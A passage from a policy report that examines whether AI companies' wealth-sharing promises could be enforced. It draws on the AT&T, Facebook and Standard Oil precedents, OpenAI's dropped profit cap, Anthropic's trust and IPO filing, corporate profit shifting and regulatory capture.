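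The decree gave the public free use of some very valuable patents, and AT&T largely complied with it for 28 years. One reason is that most of the licences cost AT&T little. More than half of the patents were useful mainly in industries where AT&T did no business and which the decree banned it from entering. A company would find a wealth-sharing agreement harder to accept, because the agreement would take part of the profit from its main business.

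The free licences were also hard to undo, because AT&T could not take back what engineers at other companies had learned about building on Bell's patents. By contrast, an AI company that promises a share of its profits has to keep that promise every year.

#### The 1984 break-up

The ban on entering other businesses constrained AT&T more as computers became important. AT&T also kept using its local networks to hold back competitors, and in 1974 the government sued again. The Department of Defense again argued that the network was too important to national security to break up. In 1981 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger urged the Justice Department to drop the case, but this time William Baxter, the head of its antitrust division, refused.

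AT&T settled with the government in 1982. On 1 January 1984, 35 years after the government first tried to break it up, AT&T gave up its 22 local telephone companies, which became seven regional ones. It kept its long-distance business, Western Electric and most of Bell Labs, and won the right to sell computers.

The separation lasted longer than the Kingsbury Commitment but was not permanent. One of the seven regional companies, later known as SBC, bought several of the others. In 2005 it bought AT&T and took its name. Each of these mergers needed approval from regulators and received it.

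### Facebook

Facebook grew much faster than Standard Oil or AT&T. Its revenue rose from about $5 billion in 2012 to $55.8 billion in 2018, so within a few years it could afford penalties that would once have crippled it.

#### WhatsApp

In 2014 Facebook asked the European Commission to approve its purchase of the messaging service WhatsApp, for which it had offered $19 billion. One concern was that Facebook might combine user data from the two services. Facebook told the Commission that it could not reliably match accounts between them automatically. The Commission approved the deal, and in August 2016 WhatsApp announced that it might link its users' phone numbers to their Facebook identities.

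The Commission found that the matching had been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known this. The European Commission's *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover* (2017) announced the penalty, which was a little under 0.5% of Facebook's 2016 revenue and less than 1% of what Facebook had offered for WhatsApp. The maximum was 1% of revenue, and Agence Europe's *Facebook fined EUR110 million for providing incorrect information when it acquired WhatsApp* reported that Facebook's cooperation had roughly halved the fine.

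The Commission fined Facebook for misleading it about whether the company could match the accounts. Facebook had made no commitment about what it would do, although the case is often described as a broken promise. The Commission also let the merger stand, because it had concluded in 2014 that the deal would be acceptable even if Facebook could match the accounts.

The Commission could have asked for a binding commitment to keep the accounts separate. EU law allows fines of up to 10% of turnover for breaking such a commitment, and in some cases lets the Commission undo the merger. Similarly, an AI company that tells the public it expects to share its wealth can at most be guilty of misleading people, unless someone turns the statement into a duty.

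#### The privacy order

In 2012 Facebook settled a case with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, by accepting a binding order that barred it from misrepresenting how it shared users' information. The order also required it to run a "reasonable" privacy programme.

The FTC (2019) later alleged that Facebook broke this order almost at once. When people used an app on Facebook, the app's developer could also collect data about their friends. Four months after the order became final, Facebook removed the notice about this from its main privacy page and went on sharing the data, even when the friends had chosen stricter settings. In 2014 Facebook announced that it would stop, but the FTC alleged that some developers still had access in 2018. The FTC also alleged that Facebook was often easier on developers who broke its rules if it was making money from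 them.

Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, almost 20 times the largest privacy penalty any company had paid before. The payment equalled about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue and 23% of its profit, according to Simons, Phillips and Wilson (2019), in *Statement of Chairman Joe Simons*. When Facebook accepted the original order in 2012, $5 billion was about a year's revenue. By 2018 the company took in that much in less than five weeks.

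The FTC approved the settlement by three votes to two. The majority argued that a court would have ordered much less, citing a case against the satellite television company Dish Network for illegal telemarketing. The theoretical maximum penalty in that case was more than $727 billion, but the judge awarded $168 million, about 12% of Dish's profits. A judge would have less freedom to reduce a debt under a wealth-sharing agreement, because the contract fixes the sum.

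In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, Chopra (2019) argued that the violations followed directly from Facebook's business of profiling users for advertisers. On that view, a fine that left the business unchanged would also leave the incentive to break the order. Chopra also complained that the majority had not estimated how much Facebook gained by breaking it. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank that thought the penalty was excessive, quoted this complaint in *Facebook’s $5 Billion Privacy Fine Almost Certainly Too High*. Without an estimate of the gain, no one can say whether breaking the order was an efficient breach. Facebook's revenue from 2013 to 2018 came to about $162 billion, so the violations would have covered the $5 billion fine if they had added a little over 3% to that revenue (leaving aside the cost of earning it).

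The 2019 settlement also changed how Facebook was run. It set up a privacy committee of independent directors, and Mark Zuckerberg could not use his votes alone to remove them for doing their job in good faith. He had to certify every quarter that the company was following its privacy programme, and could face criminal penalties for a false statement. The outside assessor could no longer rely mainly on what managers said. Simons and colleagues doubted that any court would have imposed changes like these, since the FTC could not have proved that Facebook's existing board was illegal. A counterparty might therefore get stronger oversight by negotiating for it than by suing.

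#### Enforcement since 2019

In May 2023 the FTC accused the company, by then called Meta, of failing to comply fully with the new order as well, and proposed to ban it from making money from data about users under 18. Meta disputed the accusation and went to court to challenge the FTC's power to change the settlement.

In 2020 the FTC also sued to break up Facebook by making it sell Instagram and WhatsApp, which Facebook had bought in 2012 and 2014. Joseph Simons, the FTC's chairman, had already warned that Facebook's plan to combine the services could make a break-up harder, according to the Benton Institute's *FTC Chairman Simons says breaking up Facebook would be hard to do*. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta because the FTC had not proved that it still held a monopoly, given the competition from TikTok and YouTube. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

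The European Union's Digital Markets Act bars the largest platforms from combining personal data across their services without users' consent, and allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million under the Act, a little over 0.1% of its 2024 revenue, for making Europeans either accept personalised advertising or pay for a subscription. Meta then agreed to offer Europeans a version with less personalised advertising from January 2026. The threat of further, larger fines probably influenced that decision more than the €200 million did.

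### What the lasting duties had in common

| Duty | How precise it was | Who monitored it | Did the penalty grow with the company? | Could the enforcer restructure the company? | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil, 1892 order | Very: the court listed the banned acts | Nobody, until a rival complained | No | Ohio could revoke charters, but only its own | Hardly at all |
| AT&T, 1913 commitment | Fairly | Justice Department and rival companies | No | Only by suing | About eight years |
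| AT&T, 1956 decree | Very: it covered 7,820 existing patents | Justice Department and anyone who wanted a licence | No | Only by suing again | 28 years |
| Facebook, 2012 order | Partly: the privacy programme had to be "reasonable" | The FTC and an assessor that Facebook hired | Not automatically | Only with Facebook's agreement | Four months, according to the FTC |
| Facebook, 2014 statement to the EU | Clear, but not a promise | European Commission | Yes, up to 1% of turnover | Not over this statement | Two years |

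Precise terms helped but were not enough. Ohio's order was about as exact as a court could make it, and Standard Oil evaded it by changing its legal form. The patent licences were harder to evade because they applied to particular assets, however AT&T restructured. A wealth-sharing agreement with an exact profit formula could fail as Ohio's order did if the company changed its legal form.

The people who watched most closely were those who stood to gain. Rice had six shares and an old grudge, and he found out more about the trust than the state of Ohio had in five years. A company that wanted one of AT&T's patents would know immediately if AT&T refused to license it, but Facebook's users had no such way to tell that a developer had collected their data. The recipients of a windfall would have good reason to check the company's figures, but they would need access to its accounts, the kind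 of access Standard Oil refused to give.

No penalty in these cases rose automatically with what the company gained. The European fines came closest, since their maximum is a share of turnover, but the Commission has set fines far below that maximum. The Windfall Clause also has no penalty that rises with profits, only a payment that does.

Restructuring worked in both 1911 and 1984, after rules about conduct had failed. It also took decades and depended on officials who were willing to go through with it. Only the federal government could do it. Ohio tried to discipline a national business but had power only over its own state's charters, and a single country might be in a similar position with an AI company that operates worldwide. A charity that is owed money under a contract could not break up the company.

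Five duties at three companies are too few to show which of these features mattered most. How much each duty burdened the company may explain as much as any of them. AT&T suggested most of the 1956 terms itself and could comply with them easily. In contrast, Ohio's order threatened the basis of Standard Oil's business, and the FTC's order restricted data sharing that helped Facebook grow.

### The cases nobody wrote about

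Companies probably break their promises less often than the famous cases alone suggest. When a company obeys an order for twenty years, nobody writes a history of it and no court has to rule on it. Regulators also choose whom to pursue, and they pay most attention to large companies they already suspect.

However, some violations never come to light, which biases the record the other way. If Rice had not asked to swap his one share, Standard Oil's winding-up might have looked like slow but honest compliance. The FTC began the investigation that led to the $5 billion penalty only after newspapers reported in 2018 that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. That was more than five years after the first alleged violation.

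A fairer test would take every order a regulator issued in a given year, before anyone knew which companies would grow, and follow them all for decades. It would compare the companies that became dominant with those that did not. It would still miss undetected violations, and a dominant AI developer would have better tools for hiding them than Standard Oil had.

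## How AI companies have treated their own limits on profit

Some AI companies have tried to limit their own profits, starting before they had any, whereas governments imposed the limits on Standard Oil, AT&T and Facebook. OpenAI went furthest when it capped what its investors could earn in 2019 and promised anything above the cap to a non-profit. It removed the cap in October 2025, when it was worth about $500 billion, and no court has found that this was illegal.

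### The 2019 cap

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, benefits all of humanity. By 2019 it wanted billions of dollars for computing power, more than donors were likely to give, so it set up a for-profit company, OpenAI LP, which could raise money from investors but remained under the non-profit's control.

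OpenAI (2019) capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Someone who invested $10 million could get back at most $1 billion, and if the stake would have been worth $5 billion without the cap, the other $4 billion belonged to the non-profit. OpenAI expected that if it succeeded, it would make far more than it owed investors and staff, so most of the money would go to the non-profit.

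OpenAI added some protections. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the mission came first, even if they lost their whole stake. Only a minority of the non-profit's board could hold stakes in the company, and those members could not vote on payouts to investors. But OpenAI warned that it might "update our implementation as the world changes".

OpenAI negotiated the profit cap separately with each investor and expected the multiple to fall in later rounds. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in July 2019, was not part of the first round. By 2021 the chief executive, Sam Altman, described the cap as "single digits now", according to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, a forum post that collected the evidence. Without a full list of the caps, outsiders could not work out how much the non-profit stood to receive.

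OpenAI later loosened the cap for its earliest backers. In 2023 The Economist reported a rule change that would raise the 100-times limit by 20% a year from 2025. If those increases compounded, the limit would reach about 620 times after ten years and 1,540 times after fifteen.

### Why investors wanted it gone

For several years the cap cost investors nothing, because their returns were far below it. By early 2025 investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion. If the company was worth $3 billion or less when the first investors bought in, their stakes had grown at least a hundredfold, before accounting for dilution from new shares.

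OpenAI also needed much more money, and new investors tied their funding to a restructuring. Those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could reportedly ask for it back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. The Japanese group SoftBank led a $40 billion round in 2025 and disclosed that the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Investors would get ordinary shares with no cap on their returns. The non-profit would also get shares and spend the proceeds on causes such as health and education, but it would no longer oversee the business.

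The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is headquartered, both supervise charities. Kathy Jennings of Delaware had opened a review that October, and she and California's Rob Bonta pressed OpenAI to change the plan. Other critics petitioned Bonta to intervene. OpenAI (2025) replied in a letter to Bonta that it was complying with its legal obligations and that many of the petition's arguments failed when the facts were presented fairly.

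In May 2025 OpenAI made a real concession by announcing that the non-profit would stay in control after all, but it still dropped the profit cap. Altman told staff that a capped structure had made sense when it looked as though one AGI project might dominate, but not in a world with many strong AI companies.

That argument is reasonable if competition keeps profits down. But it means that the cap was designed for the case in which one company pulls far ahead, and OpenAI kept no way to restore it if that happens.

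OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The foundation also received a warrant (a right to buy more shares at a set price) that pays off if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

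In the deal Microsoft negotiated, it gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's foundation had independent financial advisers, but most of its board members would also be directors of the company.

### What the foundation gained and lost

Which arrangement gives the non-profit more depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Its old claim was worth little unless the company earned more than the caps allowed, but above that point the non-profit was entitled to every additional dollar. The foundation now gets 26 cents of each dollar from the start.

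The size of the old claim depends on the caps, so any example has to assume a figure. Suppose investors and staff could together take at most $1 trillion, and the non-profit received nothing until they had taken it. Suppose also that OpenAI issues no new shares, so the foundation keeps its 26%. Leaving the warrant aside for now, the two claims in 2040 would be worth:

| Value of OpenAI in 2040 | Non-profit's claim under the cap | Foundation's 26% |
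|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $350 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The warrant would narrow the gap only a little. The foundation's stake implies that OpenAI was worth $500 billion at the recapitalisation, so a tenfold rise in the share price would value the company at $5 trillion if it issued no new shares. OpenAI's description of the warrant omits the number of shares it covers. If it covered one new share for every ten existing ones, the foundation would have about $2.9 trillion when the company was worth $10 trillion.

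Even an enormous warrant could not raise the foundation's stake to $9 trillion. The foundation has to pay for the new shares, and if the set price is ten times the 2025 price, its purchases cannot push the share price below that level. The other owners' 74% of the original shares would therefore be worth at least $3.7 trillion, leaving the foundation with at most $6.3 trillion.

The old claim could be better even if a huge gain is unlikely. Suppose OpenAI will be worth either $500 billion or $10 trillion in 2040. The old claim is then worth more on average if the chance of $10 trillion is above about 2%.

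The result could reverse if investors' total limit also rose by 20% a year. A limit of $1 trillion in 2025 would then reach about $15.4 trillion by 2040, and the non-profit would get nothing even if OpenAI were worth $10 trillion. The Economist's report was about the 100-times cap, so the other caps may not have risen. If they did, the non-profit had already lost most of its windfall to the rule change, and the recapitalisation left it better off.

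New investment would reduce the non-profit's claim under either structure. If OpenAI issued enough shares to halve the foundation's stake, the foundation would own $1.3 trillion of a $10 trillion company instead of $2.6 trillion. Under the old structure, each new investor would have added another capped claim ahead of the non-profit's.

Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, defended the change in *Built to benefit everyone* by arguing that the foundation now had a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives. The foundation plans to start with $25 billion for curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. Removing the cap may also have made OpenAI more valuable by letting it raise money that investors would otherwise have withheld.

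Critics answer that OpenAI dropped its promise to cap profits just as that promise was becoming valuable. Daily Journal reported that a lawyer for Elon Musk, who sued over the change, compared it to a museum gift shop taking over the museum and selling the Picassos. The comparison is a little unfair, because the foundation received shares worth $130 billion in return. But unless the caps had already risen too high for profits to reach, the critics are right about extreme profits, which are the main reason to have a wealth-sharing agreement. The foundation gave up a claim on most of an enormous fortune in exchange for a smaller share of a fortune of any size.

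### What the attorneys general obtained

Both attorneys general could have gone to court to challenge the deal, so OpenAI needed them not to object. According to Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Jennings obtained commitments that:

- the foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them
- the directors consider only the mission, and not shareholders' money, when they decide on safety and security
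- a safety committee of the foundation can halt the release of a model
- the foundation has access to the company's research, technology and staff
- within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors stay off the company's board

California Attorney General Bonta put similar terms into a memorandum that OpenAI signed on 27 October 2025 (California Attorney General, 2025). It requires 21 days' notice before the foundation consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, weaker rights for the foundation's special shares, or a move of either headquarters out of California. Bonta can hire experts to review such a change at the foundation's expense. The company must also publish an annual report on its progress towards the mission.

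OpenAI's memorandum with California's attorney general looks enforceable. It identifies both parties, gives a San Francisco court power over disputes and ends only if both sides agree in writing. But its terms apply only to the parties, so only the attorney general could sue OpenAI to enforce it. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a non-profit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. In both states, the public depends on one elected official being willing to act.

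California Attorney General Rob Bonta would also have limited grounds for a lawsuit. His right to be notified of a change does not let him veto it, so he would need some other legal basis for stopping it, probably in charity law. The OpenAI Foundation controls the company only while it holds its special shares, and the foundation's board can decide to give them up.

The memorandum mostly protects the foundation's control of the company and does little to protect the foundation's income. It does not restore the cap, guarantee the foundation a minimum share of the company or stop the foundation from selling its stake. One term does share some of OpenAI's wealth directly, by requiring the company to give the foundation staff, technology and other support free of charge. If they disagree about how much the foundation reasonably needs, the foundation's board decides.

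At the recapitalisation, seven of the eight directors of OpenAI's foundation also sat on the company's board, so in most disputes the same people would be on both sides. OpenAI agreed to move one more director off the company's board within a year and to train the others on their separate duties. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that experts and advocates were still concerned. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the foundation's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the non-profit had ever imposed its values on the business.

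The non-profit tried to exercise its control once, in November 2023, when its board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Almost all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board. The directors had clear legal authority over the company but could not use it, because the staff could leave and take most of the company's value with them.

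### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk co-founded OpenAI, gave it $38 million and later started a competitor, xAI. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman, its president Greg Brockman and Microsoft. He argued that his donations had created a charitable trust, which obliged OpenAI to use them for its original mission, and that the defendants had unjustly enriched themselves. He wanted the court to undo OpenAI's move away from its non-profit structure. OpenAI replied that his donations came without conditions and that it had needed to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind (The Decoder, 2026).

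The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. On 18 May, the nine jurors took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

Musk had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal. Counted back from the day he sued, the cut-off dates for his three claims were August 2021, August 2022 and November 2021, as reported in IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). The jurors found that any harm to Musk had come before those dates, so they never considered whether OpenAI had broken a promise.

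Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that he would struggle, because the timing was a question of fact and the jury had "a substantial amount of evidence" for its finding, as Fortune (2026) reported. Even if Musk won the appeal, he would probably only get a court to consider his main claims for the first time.

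When a company changes slowly, it can be hard to know when to sue. OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, took larger investments over the following years and removed its cap on investors' profits in 2025. A donor who sued in 2019 would have struggled to prove any loss, and by 2024 Musk had missed the deadline to sue.

A promise of yearly payments is safer in this respect, because each missed payment normally starts a new deadline for suing. The risk is greater with a single event, such as the sale of a business, whose effect on the payments may not appear for a decade.

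### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, has not capped its investors' profits. It has focused instead on who chooses its directors. In 2023 the company, a public benefit corporation, gave a special class of shares to a new body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the shares let the trustees elect a gradually increasing number of directors.

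The trust has five seats, for people with no financial interest in Anthropic. Anthropic chose the first trustees, who elect their successors. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company expected most changes to the trust to need the agreement of both the trustees and either the board or the other stockholders. But a large enough majority of stockholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. The required majority rises as the trust gains power, on the theory that Anthropic will have had time by then to fix mistakes in the design.

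That override is a sensible precaution for an experiment, but it also lets people whose returns the trust might one day reduce overrule it. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found no override in the company's charter as it stood shortly before Anthropic filed to go public, so it was presumably in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. According to an Anthropic statement quoted in *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, the company can enforce that agreement, and so can groups of stockholders that have held enough shares for long enough, which gives the public no right to sue.

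Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. In its *Form S-1* (2026), the company said the trust would generally elect and remove a majority of the board. It also described a new share for its seven co-founders that carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the other directors. The first draft of the filing did not include this share, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026).

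The trust cannot choose a majority of the board on its own. It elects three of the seven directors, and other stockholders elect three more. The trust nominates the seventh, but that director also needs the consent of a committee that the founders are expected to control, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust.

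The founders' advantage can end, but no date is set. If the company that holds their special share has fewer than three founders in it for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the share disappears, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that Anthropic also planned for the possibility that the trust's shares would go away, to keep its options open "if circumstances change". Directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions.

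Neither Anthropic's trust nor its status as a public benefit corporation obliges it to share its profits. The trust's shares carry no right to dividends or sale proceeds, so trustees who wanted the company to give money away could only choose directors who agreed with them. Delaware law lets the directors of such a corporation weigh the public interest, but only stockholders with large enough holdings can sue them for failing to.

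Anthropic's co-founders have separately pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. They held about $99 billion in stock at the latest private price, so the pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). The company described the pledge in its filing as voluntary and revocable. American courts sometimes enforce pledges to a particular charity, but they would have little reason to enforce one the donors openly reserved the right to withdraw.

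Anthropic has also pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, Head Topics reported. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL said was expected, 5% would be worth $75 billion. A transfer of stock would be much harder to reverse than the founders' pledge, because the fund would own the shares.

### DeepMind's attempt to separate from Google

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for independence under a separate legal structure, partly because they thought a single corporation should not control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that they had proposed a structure of the kind some non-profits use, and that Google had ended the talks.

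DeepMind's founders had much more leverage before Google bought the laboratory, because they could have refused to sell without a binding guarantee of independence. Once Google owned DeepMind, it did not need to agree to anything, and in 2023 it merged the laboratory with its other main AI group.

### Who had to agree

A limit in a company's own structure lasts only as long as the people who can change it choose to keep it. OpenAI could replace its cap openly because the non-profit's board agreed, whereas Standard Oil had to reorganise to get around Ohio's order. Anthropic's stockholders can overrule its trustees, and Google could refuse DeepMind outright.

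A company would find it harder to evade a government it owed money under a contract, because the government's officials would not sit on its board and it could not change the contract without their consent. OpenAI gave up its plan to end the non-profit's control when two attorneys general objected, so outside pressure can work on an AI company. But an outside government can also accept a smaller or different benefit. The attorneys general let OpenAI remove its profit cap in return for shares for the non-profit, and many states accepted less than the full disputed payments from tobacco companies.

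Of these arrangements, the California memorandum is the closest to a contract with a government. It is barely a year old, and OpenAI has had little reason to break it.

OpenAI removed its profit cap largely because it needed money from investors who disliked the cap. A dominant company already earning a windfall would depend much less on new investors, so it might not face that pressure. It would also have less reason to worry about the attorneys general of Delaware and California.

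## What studies of tax avoidance and lobbying show about enforcement by governments

The negotiations between two attorneys general and OpenAI are only one example of how governments deal with rich companies. Taxation provides many more, because governments around the world claim a share of company profits each year. Tax authorities can also inspect accounts and punish evasion, which a charity holding a contract could not do. If governments with those powers still fail to collect their share, the beneficiaries of a wealth-sharing agreement will probably have similar trouble.

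Companies pay most of the tax that governments ask for. Much of their tax avoidance is legal, and sometimes a government helps them do it.

### How much profit companies shift

Profit shifting means moving profits on paper from the country where a company earned them to one with lower taxes. Companies do not publish the amounts, so economists infer them. *The Missing Profits of Nations* (Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman, 2022) compared the profits firms report with the wages they pay. Local firms in Ireland reported about 50 cents of profit for every dollar of wages, while foreign-owned firms there reported about $8. In high-tax countries, foreign-owned firms reported slightly less profit per dollar of wages than local ones.

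Tørsløv and colleagues assumed that without profit shifting, foreign-owned firms in a tax haven would make the same profit per dollar of wages as local firms. If local firms in Ireland made about 50 cents per dollar of wages, and foreign-owned firms there paid $10 billion in wages and reported $80 billion in profit, about $75 billion of that profit would count as shifted. By this method, multinationals shifted $616 billion to havens in 2015, or 36% of the profits they made outside their home countries. American companies shifted more than half of their foreign profits, and those from other countries shifted about a quarter.

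The economists found that foreign-owned firms using more machinery and fewer workers could explain at most a tenth of the gap. They also added up the unusually large royalties, fees and interest flowing into tax havens, which came to $649 billion, close to the first estimate.

Hodge objected in *The “Missing Profits of Nations” Mistakes Tax Competition for Tax Evasion* that countries are entitled to attract companies with low taxes. That is a fair point about blame, and much of the profit shifting is legal. It matters less here, because a recipient loses the same money whether the company avoids payment legally or illegally.

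A company can shift profit by setting artificial prices for sales between its subsidiaries, or by having one subsidiary lend to another at high interest. It can also move patents and algorithms to a subsidiary in a tax haven and have that subsidiary charge the rest of the group for using them. An AI company could do this with its models. Tax law requires subsidiaries to charge each other what unrelated companies would, but nobody knows what that price is for a leading AI model if no company has sold one.

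The Windfall Clause would avoid these particular tricks by counting the profit of the whole group, which can make a large difference. Apple reported group profits of €55.3 billion in 2016, but Tørsløv and colleagues found only €2 billion when they added up the profits of its subsidiaries in Orbis, a large commercial database of company accounts.

In *Global profit shifting, 1975–2023*, Gidron, Wier and Zucman updated earlier estimates and found that companies shifted about $1.04 trillion, or 34% of foreign profits, in 2023. This cost governments 7.6% of their corporate tax revenue, down from 8.4% in 2015. If shifting had kept growing at its earlier rate, it would have passed 40% of foreign profits.

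American companies account for the whole decline in profit shifting since 2018. The share of foreign profits they shifted fell from more than half that year to 41% in 2023, while the share for other companies rose from 27% to 31%. The decline began just after Congress cut the American corporate tax rate from 35% to 21% and added new rules against shifting. Gidron and colleagues cautioned that the timing does not prove the law caused the decline. If it did, a home government can restrain its own companies, although this one did so partly by lowering their taxes.

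Governments have lost more revenue by cutting corporate tax rates than through companies shifting profits. The average corporate tax rate around the world fell from 49% in 1985 to 24% in 2018, partly because countries were competing for investment. That cut halves the revenue from the same profits. Corporate tax revenue held steady as a share of world income only because profits grew faster than other income. A wealth-sharing agreement could weaken in the same way, with the company always paying what it owes but successive governments agreeing to reduce the amount.

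Countries also compete to collect tax from companies. *The Missing Profits of Nations* (2018), an earlier version of the study, argued that tax authorities in high-tax countries have little incentive to pursue profits in havens. They mostly pursue profits booked in other high-tax countries, and so take revenue from each other. Several recipients of a windfall might likewise fight over their shares instead of pursuing the company.

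### Ireland's fight not to collect from Apple

In 2016 the European Commission decided that Ireland had given Apple unlawful tax advantages from 1991 to 2014. Two Irish rulings had approved how Apple divided its profits within the group. The Commission ordered Ireland to recover €14.3 billion, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Commission v. Ireland and Others (C-465/20 P)* (2024).

Ireland did not want the money and sued to overturn the order to collect it from Apple. It won in the EU's lower court in 2020, in a case IEU Monitoring (2024) lists as *Ireland v Commission*. The higher court reversed that ruling in September 2024 and confirmed that Ireland had to collect the money (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-465/20 P*, 2024). Apple was disappointed and insisted that "there has never been a special deal", CNN (2024) reported.

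Ireland had sensible reasons to resist. As Tørsløv and colleagues pointed out, a tax haven that taxes a huge amount of foreign profit at a low rate can collect more, relative to its income, than a country with high rates. Ireland received more shifted profit than any other country in 2023, about $184 billion by Gidron and colleagues' estimate. Its reputation with other multinationals could easily have been worth more than €14.3 billion from one company.

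Apple paid from an escrow account it had funded in 2018, so it no longer controlled the money when it lost the case. But the sum was only about two months of Apple's 2024 profit, and the final judgment came 33 years after the first of the disputed tax years. Ireland collected only because the EU had authority over it. If the United States were owed a windfall and preferred not to collect it, no higher body could force it to.

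### The exemption for American companies

In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that large multinationals should pay at least 15% tax on their profits wherever they book them. The European Union, Britain, Japan and others began applying the minimum in 2024.

Suppose a group earns $1 billion in a haven that taxes it at 5%. The missing 10%, or $100 million, is the "top-up", and three sets of countries can claim it in turn:

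- the haven itself, through a domestic top-up tax
- the group's home country, if the haven does not collect
- other countries where the group operates, if the home country does not collect either

The final step keeps a home country from sheltering its own companies, because somebody else will tax them if it doesn't.

The United States objected to the minimum tax. Congress considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries whose taxes it judged unfair to American companies, but dropped the idea after the other members of the G7 group of rich democracies gave way in June 2025. According to Mayer Brown (2026), they agreed to exempt corporate groups with an American parent from the second and third steps, on the grounds that American law already taxes those groups' profits well enough. The wider group of countries behind the minimum tax adopted the exemption on 5 January 2026, when the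 United States was the only country to have qualified for it (Alvarez & Marsal, 2026).

American groups still owe domestic top-up taxes (EY, 2026). In the example, an American group would pay the $100 million if the haven charged such a tax. If the haven did not, no other country could collect the money under the agreement, and the group would owe only what American law required. The exemption covers financial years from 2026 and did not cancel what companies owed for 2024 and 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *‘Side by Side’ Global Tax Deal Tests Pillar Two’s Staying Power* (2026). Milin and Georges, in *The OECD’s “Side-by-Side” System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, preferred this outcome to losing the tax altogether.

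The companies' home government obtained this exemption for them, without any company having to break a rule or win a lawsuit, and more than 140 countries accepted it less than five years after the original agreement. A wealth-sharing agreement that relied on foreign governments to collect from OpenAI, Anthropic or NVIDIA, all American companies, could meet the same resistance. The risk is greatest if the agreement sends the money abroad, because the US government has its own reasons to want tax from American companies but no obvious reason to help other countries get a share.

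### When influence becomes capture

Episodes like these, which critics often call regulatory capture, may instead involve a company influencing officials without capturing them, or officials favouring a company for their own reasons.

The best-known theory of regulatory capture comes from the economist George Stigler. *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) argued that an industry usually acquires regulation for its own benefit, even when the public thinks the regulation is there to restrain it. One of his examples was the American limit on oil imports, which raised the amount buyers paid by $5 billion a year or more. He thought informed voters would have rejected the limit, but each voter lost too little to bother studying oil quotas, while the oil companies gained enough to care a great deal.

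Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing short-distance freight to them. States allowed heavier trucks where railways mainly carried goods over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks, where farmers owned more trucks, and where the roads were better. The first two patterns fit his theory, but states with worse roads may have set lower limits just to protect them.

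Stigler also explained that industries often prefer rules that keep out competitors over cash from the government, because new companies would enter the industry and claim a share of the cash. Relief from a wealth-sharing agreement would benefit only the companies that signed it, so by Stigler's logic it would be an unusually attractive favour to lobby for.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complained that scholars following Stigler had diagnosed capture too easily. They did not accept a benefit to the industry as sufficient evidence. They wanted anyone alleging capture to set out what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry deliberately caused an appreciable part of the move.

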